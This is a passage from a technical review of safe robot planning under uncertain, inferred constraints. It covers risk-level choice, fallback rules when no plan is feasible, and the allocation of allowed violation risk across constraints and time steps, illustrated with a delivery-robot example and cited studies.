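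An agent that has learned a constraint perfectly can still violate it by chance. This may explain why the method failed on the Biased Pendulum task, in which a cart balances a pole. The cart earns its highest reward to the left of −0.01 but must not go left of −0.015, which leaves a strip 0.005 wide where it can earn that reward safely. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 at every step. If that noise affects the cart's position in the same units, an agent that knew the boundary exactly would still cross it often while trying to stay in the strip. The violation rate remained high even with 300 demonstrations, and the competing methods did worse.

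Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a policy obeys the true constraint. They repeated each experiment 50 times but kept the true constraint the same. A direct test of 70% confidence would use many environments with different true constraints and count how often the learned constraint was strict enough. Their closest test used 500 trajectories, half of them allowed. The method's probabilities matched the true labels better than those of an earlier Bayesian method on four tasks, and about equally well on Biased Pendulum. This is useful evidence about individual trajectories, but it doesn't show how often a whole constraint is strict enough.

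### Safety gained per unit of reward lost

A single score for the trade-off would make methods easier to compare. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, by Papadopoulos and Vouros, divides the percentage by which a method reduces cost by the percentage of reward it gives up, both relative to an agent with no constraints. Their method, SafeQIL, lowers the estimated value of undemonstrated states without learning an explicit constraint. They trained it and several competing methods on 40 human demonstrations per task, with three random seeds.

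| Task | Cost removed by SafeQIL | Reward lost by SafeQIL | SafeQIL's ratio | Best rival's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 30% | 81% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 93% | 54% | 1.71 | 1.78 |
| Pressing buttons | 77% | 120% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Pushing a box | 77% | 141% | 0.54 | 1.30 |

A loss above 100% means that the reward became negative. SafeQIL had the best ratio on one task and came close on two others. With a second version of the score, which penalises variation between seeds, it ranked first on two tasks. No method was best on every task. For example, the Bayesian constraint-learning method that did best at circling cut cost about as much as SafeQIL on the box task, but it ended with a reward of −9.05, compared with SafeQIL's −0.62.

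The ratio is a poor guide to how cautious a robot should be, because it leaves out how bad a violation is. In the delivery example, moving from the corridor to the courtyard cuts the probability of a violation by 79% and adds 40% to the trip, for a ratio of 1.97. The ramp's ratio is 0.95 and the detour's is 0.33, so the courtyard ranks first whether a violation would scuff a floor or kill someone.

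It also treats all lost reward as a result of caution, when some of it comes from poor learning. The people who recorded the demonstrations violated no constraints, yet they earned about 11.4, 24.3, 14.1 and 7.5 on the four tasks, compared with SafeQIL's 5.3, 27.1, −3.8 and −0.6. On the box task, they earned five times as much as the unconstrained agent. Safe and rewarding behaviour was therefore possible, and a better algorithm might have improved both safety and reward. Caution can also improve performance when violations make a task fail. In the bookcase experiment of Enwerem and colleagues, a higher β went with more successful placements.

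When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four or eight times as many demonstrations, nearly all the methods became less efficient, although one imitation method partly recovered with the largest set. They suggest that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over several days, so the learner saw different actions in similar situations. Subramanian and colleagues used robot demonstrations from a trained agent, which was probably more consistent. More data may therefore reduce the performance lost to caution only if the demonstrators behave consistently or the learner can tell their strategies apart.

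### Choosing a risk level from the harm

If the designer can say how bad a violation is, the risk level follows from that. Suppose a violation on a trip is as bad as losing h minutes. The robot should then choose the route with the lowest value of

minutes + h × probability of a violation.

It takes the corridor if h is below about 13, the courtyard from about 13 to 100, the ramp from 100 to 1,000, and the detour above 1,000.

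The calculation can also be run in reverse to check a chosen ε, which is useful because many people find it easier to judge a delay than a probability. A manager who picks ε = 0.05 gets the ramp, which makes sense if a violation is as bad as losing between 100 and 1,000 minutes. If the manager would rather lose a week of the robot's time than have one violation, 0.05 is too lax.

Whether the number of trips affects the break-even points depends on whether the harm recurs. If each forbidden trip does new damage, the break-even points are the same for one trip or a thousand. If the harm happens only once, such as losing permission to work at the site, the time saved grows with each trip but the harm doesn't. Over 250 trips, the ramp saves 5,000 minutes compared with the detour, so the one-off harm would have to be worth 250,000 minutes to justify the detour. This assumes that the robot could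 use the ramp for all 250 trips, and being caught early would reduce the savings.

Some harms cannot sensibly be converted into minutes, so a cap on their probability may be easier to defend. The designer also needs a separate h for each kind of violation when violations differ in severity. With costs of 2 for the corridor and 10 for the courtyard, a designer who cares about the size of the cost would never choose the courtyard, because it is slower and has a higher mean cost.

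### Matching a demonstrator's caution

A planner can also copy the level of risk that people accept. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, by McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, infers a risk tolerance together with each constraint. For every forbidden state x, the tolerance ψ(x) is the highest single-step probability of landing in x that the demonstrator will accept. The method sets ψ(x) to the largest such probability in the demonstrations, or higher if some neighbouring state would otherwise have no permitted action.

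Suppose people demonstrate how to steer a robot past a forbidden patch on an icy site, with a 1% chance of sliding into it each time. The method sets the tolerance at 0.01. If one person carelessly cuts a corner and accepts a 5% chance, the method raises the tolerance to 0.05 for every later trip. A low estimate can also be wrong, because the demonstrators may never have had a reason to take more risk.

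In their gridworld test, however, the researchers fixed the tolerance at 0.25 for every true and candidate constraint, so the test didn't show whether the method could discover an unknown tolerance. They also note that people may misjudge probabilities. *DIAL* (2025), which learns constraints from demonstrations of several tasks, similarly lists bias from experts' attitudes to risk as an obstacle.

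A bigger problem for the delivery robot is that its demonstrators face a different kind of risk. They know whether the ramp is off limits, so their driving shows how much wheel slip they tolerate near a known boundary, but not whether they would use the ramp if there were a 2% chance it was forbidden. To learn that, the company would have to watch people who are also unsure of the rules, such as new employees, or ask the manager.

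### Checking promised violation rates against real ones

A robot's actual violation rate may differ from the level its designer chooses. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) varied the permitted probability of exceeding a known cost limit in a simulated icy lake. Across 500 random seeds, the trained policies' violation rates settled at a quarter to a half of the permitted probability, so a designer who asked for 10% would have received between 2.5% and 5%.

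The extra caution can make a planner reject an acceptable route. If the delivery robot's planner overestimated every risk by a factor of two to four, it would put the courtyard's risk at 0.16 to 0.32. With ε = 0.10, the robot would reject the courtyard and take the ramp, adding 6 minutes to every trip. The designer could correct this by raising ε, but only after measuring how large the error was.

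A gap between the two rates isn't always an error, though. With ε = 0.05 and a correct posterior, the delivery robot's violation probability is 0.02, because no route has a risk between 0.02 and 0.05. Raising ε to 0.07 wouldn't change the route, but raising it to 0.08 would send the robot through the courtyard. A designer should therefore check which plan a new level would select before adopting it.

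With inferred constraints, the check requires sites whose rules the testers know and the robot doesn't. The testers could give the robot demonstrations from each site, let it choose a route in simulation, and count the sites where it breaks a rule. Even a thousand trips at one site can't replace testing at many sites. If the robot broke a rule at 5% of sites, the chance of seeing no violations at 59 independently chosen sites would be just under 5%, so a clean result would be reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 5%. The same check for a 2% rate takes 149 sites.

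## What to do when no plan is acceptable

If roadworks close the detour, every remaining route exceeds the budget under at least one of the four hypotheses, so a robot that must stay within budget under all four has no acceptable plan. It needs a fallback rule, and sensible rules lead to different routes. The ramp has the lowest probability of a violation, but the corridor has the lowest worst-case cost.

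### How a problem becomes infeasible

H1 leaves all three remaining routes. Adding H2 leaves the courtyard and the ramp, adding H3 leaves only the ramp, and adding H4 leaves nothing. Randomising doesn't help, because to stay within budget under every hypothesis, the robot could use the corridor on at most 50% of trips, the courtyard on at most 10% and the ramp on at most 25%, which adds up to only 85%.

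The less strict criteria can also rule out every plan. With the detour closed, no route satisfies a chance constraint with ε below 0.02, a CVaR limit with β above 0.92, or a safety margin with κ above 1.64.

The safe region can also split in two. Suppose a crate 2.5 metres wide stands against either the left or the right wall of a passage 4 metres wide. Either way there is a 1.5-metre gap, but a robot that must avoid both possible crate positions can't get through, even if all the floor before and beyond them is safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split among policies. A learner that must stay safe throughout may be unable to reach some safe policies, because every series of small changes leading to them passes through unsafe ones.

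*Chance constrained sets approximation* (2021) points out that a planner that obeys sampled constraints is more likely to fail as it draws more of them. In the delivery example, it fails whenever the sample includes both H3 and H4, which has a probability of 0.10 with ten samples and 0.87 with a hundred.

### "Least unsafe" has several meanings

The table compares four fallback rules with the detour closed.

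| Rule | Corridor | Courtyard | Ramp | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of a violation | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Ramp |
| Lowest mean cost | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.08 | Ramp |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 2 | 10 | 4 | Corridor |
| Fewest hypotheses broken | 2 | 1 | 1 | Courtyard (faster of the two tied routes) |

Here, minimising the worst-case cost replaces a 0.02 probability of a cost of 4 with a 0.38 probability of a cost of 2. It may still appeal to a designer who chose to obey every hypothesis because the probabilities seemed unreliable. If the robot can randomise, it minimises the worst expected cost by taking the corridor on two-thirds of trips and the ramp on the rest. This lowers the worst expected cost to 1.33 but raises the probability of a violation to 0.40, because the robot then exceeds its budget under H2, H3 and H4.

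Severity can also be measured in more than one way. *FAITH* (2026) trains a robot to maximise reward where it can still avoid a violation and to minimise peak harm where it can't. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) makes the same division. Peak harm ignores duration, so going 2 centimetres into a forbidden area for a second counts as worse than going 1 centimetre in for an hour. That may suit a collision, but not exposure to heat or radiation.

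Designers should choose the rule for this case in advance, because otherwise the software will apply its default. For example, when *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a training algorithm for CMDPs, can't find an update that meets the constraint, it makes one that only reduces the constraint violation and ignores reward. This default is reasonable, but a designer may not know about it.

### When stopping is safe

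Stopping is the right fallback only if it is safe. The delivery robot can wait at the depot, where the only harm is a late parcel, but it shouldn't wait in front of a fire exit. A quadrotor with a low battery can't hover for long. Lindner and colleagues' simulated car could stop because its default controller acted before the car reached the intersection.

A robot that stops safely still fails to deliver. Suppose that failure is as bad as losing 60 minutes. The ramp takes 20 minutes and has a 0.02 probability of a violation, so the robot should stay at the depot only if a violation is worse than losing 2,000 minutes ((60 − 20) / 0.02).

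In some systems, returning no answer is the equivalent of stopping, and the method of Chittepu and colleagues does this when a model fails its safety test. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposes the same for learning algorithms in general. It notes that an algorithm that never returned an answer would count as safe but be useless, so it recommends giving a low score to returning no answer. The delivery company also needs a fallback for these cases, such as sending a person with the parcel.

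### Relaxing the constraints

If the robot has to act, the planner can search for the smallest ε that some policy satisfies:

minimise ε over ε and π

subject to P(J_{c_θ}(π) > d) ≤ ε

This has a solution whenever the robot can do the task at all, because ε = 1 permits every plan. In the delivery example, the solution is the ramp, with ε = 0.02. But it would also return a route if the lowest available risk were 0.60, so the designer should set a maximum risk above which the robot refuses the task.

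Another approach, minimum constraint removal, finds the path that breaks the fewest constraints. *Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning* (2026) applies it to robots surrounded by movable objects, where the broken constraints correspond to the objects to clear away. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so planners usually approximate it.

A simple count gives every hypothesis the same weight, which is why the courtyard ties with the ramp in the table. Chou and colleagues avoid this by counting violations over constraints sampled from the belief. Among 1,000 samples, H3 would appear about 80 times and H4 about 20, so the ramp would violate the fewest sampled constraints. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) describes a related method that finds the smallest movement of obstacles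 that would open a path. For an inferred boundary, this roughly means preferring a small intrusion to a large one.

Slack variables let the planner exceed each limit at a price. For each hypothesis θ, the planner adds a slack ξ_θ ≥ 0 and solves:

maximise J(π) − ρ Σ w_θ ξ_θ

subject to J_{c_θ}(π) ≤ d + ξ_θ for every θ

The weight on hypothesis θ is w_θ, and ρ is the penalty coefficient for slack. Setting ρ to zero ignores the constraints, and increasing it without limit makes them as strict as possible. *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (2020) uses a similar formula for sampled constraints.

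The weights can change which route the robot takes. If they equal the posterior probabilities and reward is minus the trip time, the robot takes the corridor for ρ below about 31 and the ramp for ρ above that. If every weight is 1, it takes the corridor at any ρ, because the corridor's total slack is 2, compared with 3 for the ramp and 9 for the courtyard.

If ρ is too low, the planner may break constraints that it could have obeyed. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* proves that, for its controller, a large enough penalty keeps the slack at zero whenever the original problem has a solution. If the safe detour reopened, the delivery robot would need ρ above 333 (with posterior weights) to take it. Below that, it would keep using one of the faster routes. Slack also doesn't remove the danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) notes that relaxing the constraints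 only keeps the controller's optimisation feasible.

### Ranking the constraints

When constraints are ranked, the planner breaks less important ones to satisfy more important ones. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) compares trajectories by how badly they break the highest-priority constraints and uses lower-priority constraints only to settle ties.

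Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, extends this to uncertain outcomes. Each rule i has its own risk measure q_i, such as a mean or a CVaR, and an acceptable level γ_i. The planner minimises the excess risk

e_i(π) = max(0, q_i(π) − γ_i)

for the most important rule, then for the next rule among the policies that remain, and so on. Once a policy's risk is below γ_i, reducing it further brings no benefit. Wongpiromsarn proves that an optimal policy always exists if the set of policies is nonempty, closed and bounded, and the risks vary continuously.

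When rules are ranked, a small difference can decide which plan is chosen. Suppose the delivery robot's top rule is that the probability of a cost above 5 must be at most 0.01, and its next rule sets the same limit for the probability of any violation. The corridor and the ramp both satisfy the top rule, and the ramp comes closer to satisfying the next, so the robot takes the ramp. If the designer changes the top rule to cover costs above 3, the ramp exceeds the limit by 0.01. The robot then takes the corridor and accepts a 0.38 probability of a milder violation, because no improvement on a lower rule can make up for a worse result on a higher one.

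Solving one rank at a time can also lock in a mistake, because solving for the lower-ranked rules can't undo a poor solution for a higher-ranked one. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) tested this approach on 150 driving scenarios from Waymo's data. In two of them, the planner settled on a poor solution for one rule, and the car left the road and stopped.

A robot can infer how to rank constraints as well as the constraints themselves. Endo, Honda and Yonetani (2026), in *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions*, gave a simulated robot camera images and short instructions such as "move carefully". A language model judged whether each place was worth a detour to avoid and which of two places the robot should avoid more. If every route crossed something undesirable, the robot crossed as little as possible of the worst kind it couldn't avoid. It entered places that were always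 off limits, such as the floor around a worker on a ladder, in 0% to 6.5% of the relevant problems, depending on the environment. A planner that treated all the places as equally bad did so in 25%.

### The payload quadrotor

In 2020, Chou and colleagues tested fallback planning on a simulated quadrotor carrying a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle. After one demonstration, it was still uncertain how far the obstacle extended in one direction and how much control effort the quadrotor could safely use. The quadrotor could detect a collision or an overload only when it happened. Planned trajectories were limited to 30 time steps, and none that short could reach the goal while obeying every plausible constraint.

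The belief-based planner searched for the smallest feasible ε. Its first plan, which passed over every possible obstacle but risked overloading the quadrotor, was safe under 69.1% of the possible constraints. After a violation, the quadrotor updated its belief and switched to a new plan. The next four plans were safe under 54.9%, 56.3%, 73.9% and 98.0% of the constraints that were still possible.

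| Planner | Violations per run (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Finds the smallest feasible ε | 0.54 ± 0.94 |
| Obeys sampled constraints until no plan remains | 1.30 ± 1.36 |
| Avoids only regions known to be unsafe | 9.10 ± 4.65 |

The sampling planner kept the last plan it found before the problem became infeasible, so its result depended on the order of the samples. In the delivery example, a similar planner would stop once it had drawn both H3 and H4. If H3 came first, the robot would take the ramp. But H4 would come first 20% of the time, and the robot would then take the corridor or the courtyard. The belief-based planner avoids this dependence on order because it chooses which constraints to give up.

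The experiment gives good evidence for choosing the smallest ε when violations are recoverable. It is less relevant when a single violation could be a disaster, because the first plan still had a 31% chance of causing at least one violation. The experiment also counted a collision and an overload as equally bad.

The time limit helped make the problem infeasible, and a longer flight might have satisfied every constraint. Designers should therefore check whether they can relax a deadline before they relax a safety limit. The delivery robot, for example, might be able to wait until the roadworks finish.

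### Falling back on a known safe policy

A robot that already has a slow but safe policy can try something better and switch back when the risk gets too high. Before each action, the 2026 method of Wendl and colleagues adds the cost so far in that run to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the total reaches the budget, the robot switches to the safe policy. With a budget of 1, it would switch if the cost so far were 0.6 and the estimate were 0.5.

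The robot learns its new policy in a simulation that ends whenever the safe policy would take over. Its final reward is then a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would earn from that point, so the robot learns to avoid triggering the safe policy when it can earn more without it.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks in which the safe policy came from training under different dynamics. The method stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five, and earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that also did. They also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around three tyres, using five random seeds. The car's final policy earned roughly twice the reward of its original one, and the car stayed within the cost limit throughout.

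These results show that a fallback policy doesn't have to limit performance for long. However, the method assumes that this policy already meets the budget under every plausible model of the dynamics, so it doesn't help when no plan is acceptable. The delivery robot's safe policy was the detour, which the roadworks have closed. The method also requires observed costs, and the robot can't observe them.

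A fallback policy also has to provide the kind of safety the task requires. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes switching to a fallback that reliably reaches a goal, but warns that the robot may still violate constraints on the way.

### Does infeasibility mean the robot knows too little?

One view is that infeasibility is useful because it signals that the robot has too little information to act. Vignola and colleagues argue that without prior knowledge of the dynamics, no policy can be certified as safe. The same reasoning applies to constraints. The delivery robot's demonstrations provided little information about the three shorter routes, so a report of no safe route accurately reflects the evidence. If a fallback picks the ramp without reporting this, the people who could help won't know that the robot lacks information.

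The opposing view is that planners often find no acceptable plan because they give weight to far-fetched constraints. A designer or a language model can invent a reason to forbid any route. In experiments by Endo and colleagues, a planner that avoided every questionable place took a detour in 66.7% of the problems where none was needed. Their own method did so in 38.2%, or 42.5% when a stronger language model made the judgements. Given a description of a dry floor with a cleaning sign, the stronger model inferred a film of water too thin to see and chose a route twice as long.

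Better information helped much more than a stronger model. When the researchers gave the original model accurate written descriptions instead of ones generated from images, needless detours fell to 5.6%. This partly supports both views. The robot was too cautious, but mainly because it lacked facts a closer look could have supplied.

The planner's model can also be wrong in a way that more data wouldn't fix. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) studies robots that freeze because every path through a crowd looks unsafe, even though a safe one usually exists. Trautman found that they froze mainly because their planners ignored how people make room for one another, and that uncertainty about each person's movements mattered little. In 488 runs in a university dining hall, a planner without this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that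 included it.

The simplest check for separating these explanations is to solve the problem under each hypothesis alone. In the delivery example, every hypothesis leaves at least one permitted route, so the robot's only problem is that it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Asking the site manager whether the ramp is allowed would be enough to find a permitted route. If the ramp is allowed, the robot can take it. Otherwise, H4 must be true, and the corridor is allowed. But if a likely hypothesis forbids every route, the task itself may be forbidden, and more information might only confirm that.

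If a planner that knows the true rules finds no route, but people can do the task while following those rules, the fault is in the model or the solver. *SafeExplorer* (2026) found that standard CMDP algorithms ended training with costs up to 19 times the budget on two tasks with four-legged robots. With a different definition of cost, robots trained with these algorithms still fell at least nine times as often as those trained with the paper's method. Much safer policies were therefore possible, but the standard algorithms did not find them.

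To check for far-fetched constraints, the designer can find the least probable group of hypotheses whose removal makes a plan possible. Here that is H4 alone, with a probability of 0.02. A low probability doesn't prove that a hypothesis is far-fetched, particularly when the probability comes mostly from the prior. Records from similar sites would be better evidence. If ramps were off limits at 1 site in 50, 0.02 would be a reasonable probability for H4. If they were allowed at all 300 sites checked, the true rate would probably be below 1%, and the designer would have good reason to give H4 less weight.

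## Dividing the allowed risk among constraints and time steps

Risk allocation splits the total allowed probability of a violation, ε, into smaller limits that a planner can check separately. For example, a delivery company that allows a 0.10 probability of breaking any rule over ten trips might limit each trip to 0.01. The robot would then take the 40-minute detour every time, because even the ramp has a risk of 0.02. This limit is far stricter than the company intended, because the unknown rule is the same on all ten trips.

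### Why planners split the total

If a plan has two limits at each of ten time steps, a planner that caps the total risk has to compute the probability of violating at least one of the 20 limits, and many of the possible violations are correlated. For Gaussian errors, this probability is a multidimensional integral whose value changes with every plan the planner considers.

Boole's inequality avoids the integral. For any events A_1, …, A_n,

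P(at least one of A_1, …, A_n) ≤ P(A_1) + … + P(A_n).

If the separate limits δ_1, …, δ_n add up to at most ε, a plan that meets each of them also meets the total, however the violations are related. Each separate limit is easy to handle. If the robot's distance from a boundary has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the plan must leave a margin of

m(δ) = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

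Suppose a plan has to respect two boundaries, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the total allowed risk is ε = 0.10. An equal split gives each boundary 0.05 and needs a total margin of 1.645 + 4.935 = 6.58. Giving 0.02 to the first and 0.08 to the second needs 2.054 + 4.215 = 6.27, which is close to the smallest total possible. The second boundary should get more of the risk because, from an equal split, the same small increase in risk shrinks its margin three times as much as the first's. Reversing the split raises the total to 7.57.

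### Moving risk to the constraints that bind

The saving in this example is only 5%, but it can be much larger when a plan stays well away from some of its limits. Ono and Williams introduce risk allocation with the example of a race car, which can take a corner faster by accepting more risk there. Risk reserved for a wide straight does not shorten the lap time.

In 2008, Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, gave an algorithm that moves unused risk to where it helps:

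1. Give every constraint at every time step an equal share of ε.
2. Convert the shares into margins and find the cheapest plan that respects them.
3. Find the constraints that bind, meaning that the plan lies exactly at their margins. Stop if all of them bind or none do.
4. For each constraint that doesn't bind, calculate the probability p that the plan violates it. Reduce its share δ to αδ + (1 − α)p, where α is a setting between 0 and 1.
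5. Divide the freed risk equally among the constraints that bind, and return to step 2 until the cost stops falling.

Suppose the two boundaries each start with a risk share of 0.05, but only the second binds, and the plan has a 0.01 probability of crossing the first. With α = 0.7, the first share falls to 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.038 and the second rises to 0.062, which shrinks the second margin from 4.93 to 4.61. The previous plan still satisfies the new margins, so the cost can't rise from one round to the next.

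Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on 237 random control problems with ε = 0.05. It took 0.33 seconds on average, and its plans failed with probability 0.038, about three-quarters of the allowed risk. A sampling method took 212 seconds and used less of the risk. A faster method based on ellipsoids had almost no failures but needed nearly four times the control effort. The averages don't include a method that splits the risk equally, so they don't show how much reallocating the risk saved.

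The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best split. In the earlier example, if the robot gains by moving closer to both boundaries, both constraints bind from the start. The algorithm then stops at a total margin of 6.58, although a better split would reduce it to 6.27. Ono and Williams prove that choosing the shares is a convex problem when the cost is convex and ε is at most 0.5, so other methods can find the best split.

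Later planners choose the shares and the path together. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) does this for planners that also control the spread of the robot's errors, alternating between choosing the shares and solving for the controller. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, warn that this alternation may not converge even to a local optimum. Their planner sets the shares in the same optimisation that picks one of several prepared feedback laws, which determine how the robot corrects its errors. Some planners still split the risk equally because it is simple. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) uses the equal split and calls it the standard approximation.

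### Ten trips under one unknown rule

Dividing the allowed risk differently can't fix the delivery company's problem, because the waste comes from adding up the trips' risks. If H3 is true, all ten courtyard trips are violations, and otherwise none are, so the probability of at least one violation stays at 0.08, the same as for a single trip. Boole's inequality adds the ten risks and gives an upper bound of 0.80. If the trips were independent, the probability would be 1 − 0.92^10 = 0.57.

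With ε = 0.10 for all ten trips, the planner's treatment of risk leads to very different schedules:

| Method | Fastest acceptable schedule | Total minutes | True probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, 0.01 per trip | Detour ten times | 400 | 0 |
| Best split under Boole's inequality | Ramp five times, detour five times | 300 | 0.02 |
| Treats the rule as fixed | Courtyard ten times | 140 | 0.08 |

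Optimising the split saves 100 minutes, and recognising that the rule is fixed saves another 160. Assuming independence gives the same schedule as the best split, so it saves no further time.

The same problem affects planners that limit the expected number of violations. Ono and Kuwata's dynamic programming method, described in Tech Briefs, replaces the joint constraint with a limit on the expected sum of violation indicators, then adds that sum to the objective as a penalty with a set weight. Ten courtyard trips have an expected 0.8 violations, the same as Boole's bound. This number is useful if every violation does new damage, but it greatly overstates the probability that the robot breaks a rule at least once.

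### Counting each possible rule once

A planner can avoid the waste by checking the whole plan against each possible rule. Suppose it draws N constraints from the posterior, and let v_i(t) be 1 if the plan breaks constraint i at step t and 0 otherwise. Adding up the risk of each step gives

Σ_t (1/N) Σ_i v_i(t),

while checking whole plans gives

(1/N) Σ_i max_t v_i(t).

Of 1,000 sampled constraints, about 80 would forbid the courtyard. For ten courtyard trips, the first formula counts those 80 ten times and gives 0.80, while the second counts them once and gives 0.08. An optimiser can apply the second formula by using one yes-or-no variable per sampled constraint to record whether the plan breaks it anywhere. The Gaussian-process planner of Chou and colleagues gets the same benefit from its joint probability, without sampling.

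If the planner only needs to track whether a run has failed, it can also add that fact to the state. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) turn a joint chance constraint into a CMDP over an augmented state, which dynamic programming can solve. They also note that a planner minimising average cost over all runs may let some runs fail, within the allowed probability, because failing lowers their cost. Their planner therefore minimises the cost of safe runs only, since the energy a quadcopter saves by crashing is of no use.

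In *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, Calafiore (2026) measured how much correlation matters when the uncertainty comes from disturbances. His simulated controller had to keep position and velocity errors within limits for 15 steps. One version divided a 5% risk equally among the 30 limits. The other counted each recorded sequence of errors as one violation if it broke any limits, even if it broke several.

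As the disturbances became more correlated over time, the actual risk under the equal split fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, so the controller left more of its allowed risk unused. The whole-sequence version stayed between 3.9% and 4.7%, and its margins were 17% to 45% narrower. But the narrower margins had little effect on performance. In a test with strong correlation, the equal split performed only 0.7% worse and could start safely from 395 of 475 positions, compared with 407 for the whole-sequence version. Avoiding Boole's inequality is therefore most valuable when narrower margins open up a much better route, as they do for the delivery robot.

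### Allocating risk between obstacles and tracking errors

SCORA (sequential convex optimisation with risk allocation) plans paths for robots with complicated shapes, such as arms. *Provably Safe Trajectory Optimization in the Presence of Uncertain Convex Obstacles* (Dawson, Jasour and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for obstacles with known shapes but uncertain positions. The planner surrounds each obstacle with a "shadow", an enlarged region that contains the real obstacle with probability 1 − ε. If the robot stays out of the shadow, its risk of hitting that obstacle is at most ε. At each time step, the planner finds the largest shadow that doesn't touch the robot. It adds up the corresponding risks, and adjusts the path and how the allowed risk is divided together.

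*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (Dawson, Jasour and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to robots that don't follow their planned paths exactly. It divides the total allowed risk between δ, a limit on the risk from uncertain obstacles, and γ, the probability that tracking errors put the robot on a path whose obstacle risk exceeds δ. The probability of a collision is then at most γ + δ, and the planner chooses both values.

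The table compares SCORA's simulated collision rates with those of planners based on iterative risk allocation.

| Task | Allowed risk | SCORA | Iterative risk allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving past obstacles (2020) | 1% | 0.48% | 20.85% |
| Pick-and-place (2020) | 10% | 1.65% | 9.22% |
| Parallel parking (2023) | 20% | 15.5% | 59.1% |
| Mobile arm (2023) | 5% | 0.7% | No plan within 200 seconds |

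SCORA met the limit every time. The other planners' failures are weak evidence against iterative risk allocation itself, because Dawson and colleagues attribute them to inaccurate sampling estimates of the collision risk. The parking result also shows why a planner should include both kinds of uncertainty. Ignoring tracking errors gave a collision rate of 22.8%, and ignoring uncertainty about the other cars' positions gave 93%.

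SCORA was often more cautious than necessary. In the first task, its path was 4.56 radians long, compared with 2.35 for a planner that ignored uncertainty. On the mobile arm, it used only about a seventh of the allowed risk and planned in 0.198 seconds. Its path cost was 2.21, about 12% more than the 1.97 of a planner that ignored tracking errors, but that planner had a collision rate of 5.1%.

Part of this caution probably comes from adding up each obstacle's risk over time, even though the obstacles don't move. Suppose the robot takes ten steps to pass an obstacle and stays outside the same shadow, which has a risk of 0.005, at every step. SCORA adds this up to a total risk of 0.05, but the true risk is at most 0.005. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, avoid this by checking one shadow per obstacle against the whole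 region the robot passes through. Their bound doesn't depend on path length, and it holds for the system's lifetime.

Dividing risk between different kinds of uncertainty is still useful for inferred constraints. If the delivery robot uses the courtyard, the unknown rule takes up 0.08 of the robot's allowed risk of ε = 0.10, however many trips it makes. The remaining 0.02 can cover wheel slips. If slips on different trips are independent, each of ten trips can have a slip risk of 0.002.

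### When to add the risks

Treating violations as perfectly correlated is safe only if the same rule applies throughout. If the site manager redraws the rules before each trip, with the same probabilities every time, ten courtyard trips have a 0.57 probability of at least one violation, but a planner that assumes a fixed rule still calculates 0.08. If the rules change once, after five trips, the probability is 1 − 0.92² = 0.15. A designer who knows only that the rules change at most once can apply Boole's inequality to the two periods, which gives an upper bound of 0.16.

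Separate unknown rules also need separate shares of the allowed risk. Suppose a route passes through ten gates, and each gate is independently off limits with probability 0.01. The robot has a 0.096 probability of using at least one forbidden gate, very close to Boole's bound of 0.10. Axelrod and his co-authors likewise point out that the bound is almost tight for rare, independent collisions with obstacles. The bound is exact for hypotheses that can't both be true. A robot that uses the courtyard on some trips and the ramp on others breaks a rule if H3 or H4 is true, so its risk is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.

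A planner should divide the allowed risk ε among rules that could fail separately, but not among repeated uses of the same rule. If the relationship between the rules is unknown, Boole's inequality is the safe choice.

### Guarantees over repeated planning

A controller that plans again after every action has another total to consider. The bookcase controller of Enwerem and colleagues makes a new plan every 50 milliseconds of simulated time, and the exact version of its problem guarantees that each plan is safe with probability at least β. By Boole's inequality, the probability that all T plans are safe is at least

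1 − T(1 − β).

At β = 0.95, this guarantees a probability of only 0.50 after 10 plans, which cover half a second. The lower bound falls to zero after 20 plans and to −4 after 100, so it is uninformative from 20 plans onward.

Guaranteeing a probability of 0.95 over 100 plans would require β = 0.9995. But the controller's risk estimate at β = 0.95 already comes from its worst sample, so raising β would have no effect without many more samples.

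Calafiore's method has the same limitation. It certifies a risk of at most 4.7% for each plan, and multiplying this by the number of plans gives a bound above 100% for more than 21 plans, which guarantees nothing. Even so, none of the 40 test runs of 35 steps had a violation. To avoid the multiplication, he suggests recalibrating during operation or adding a robust backup controller.

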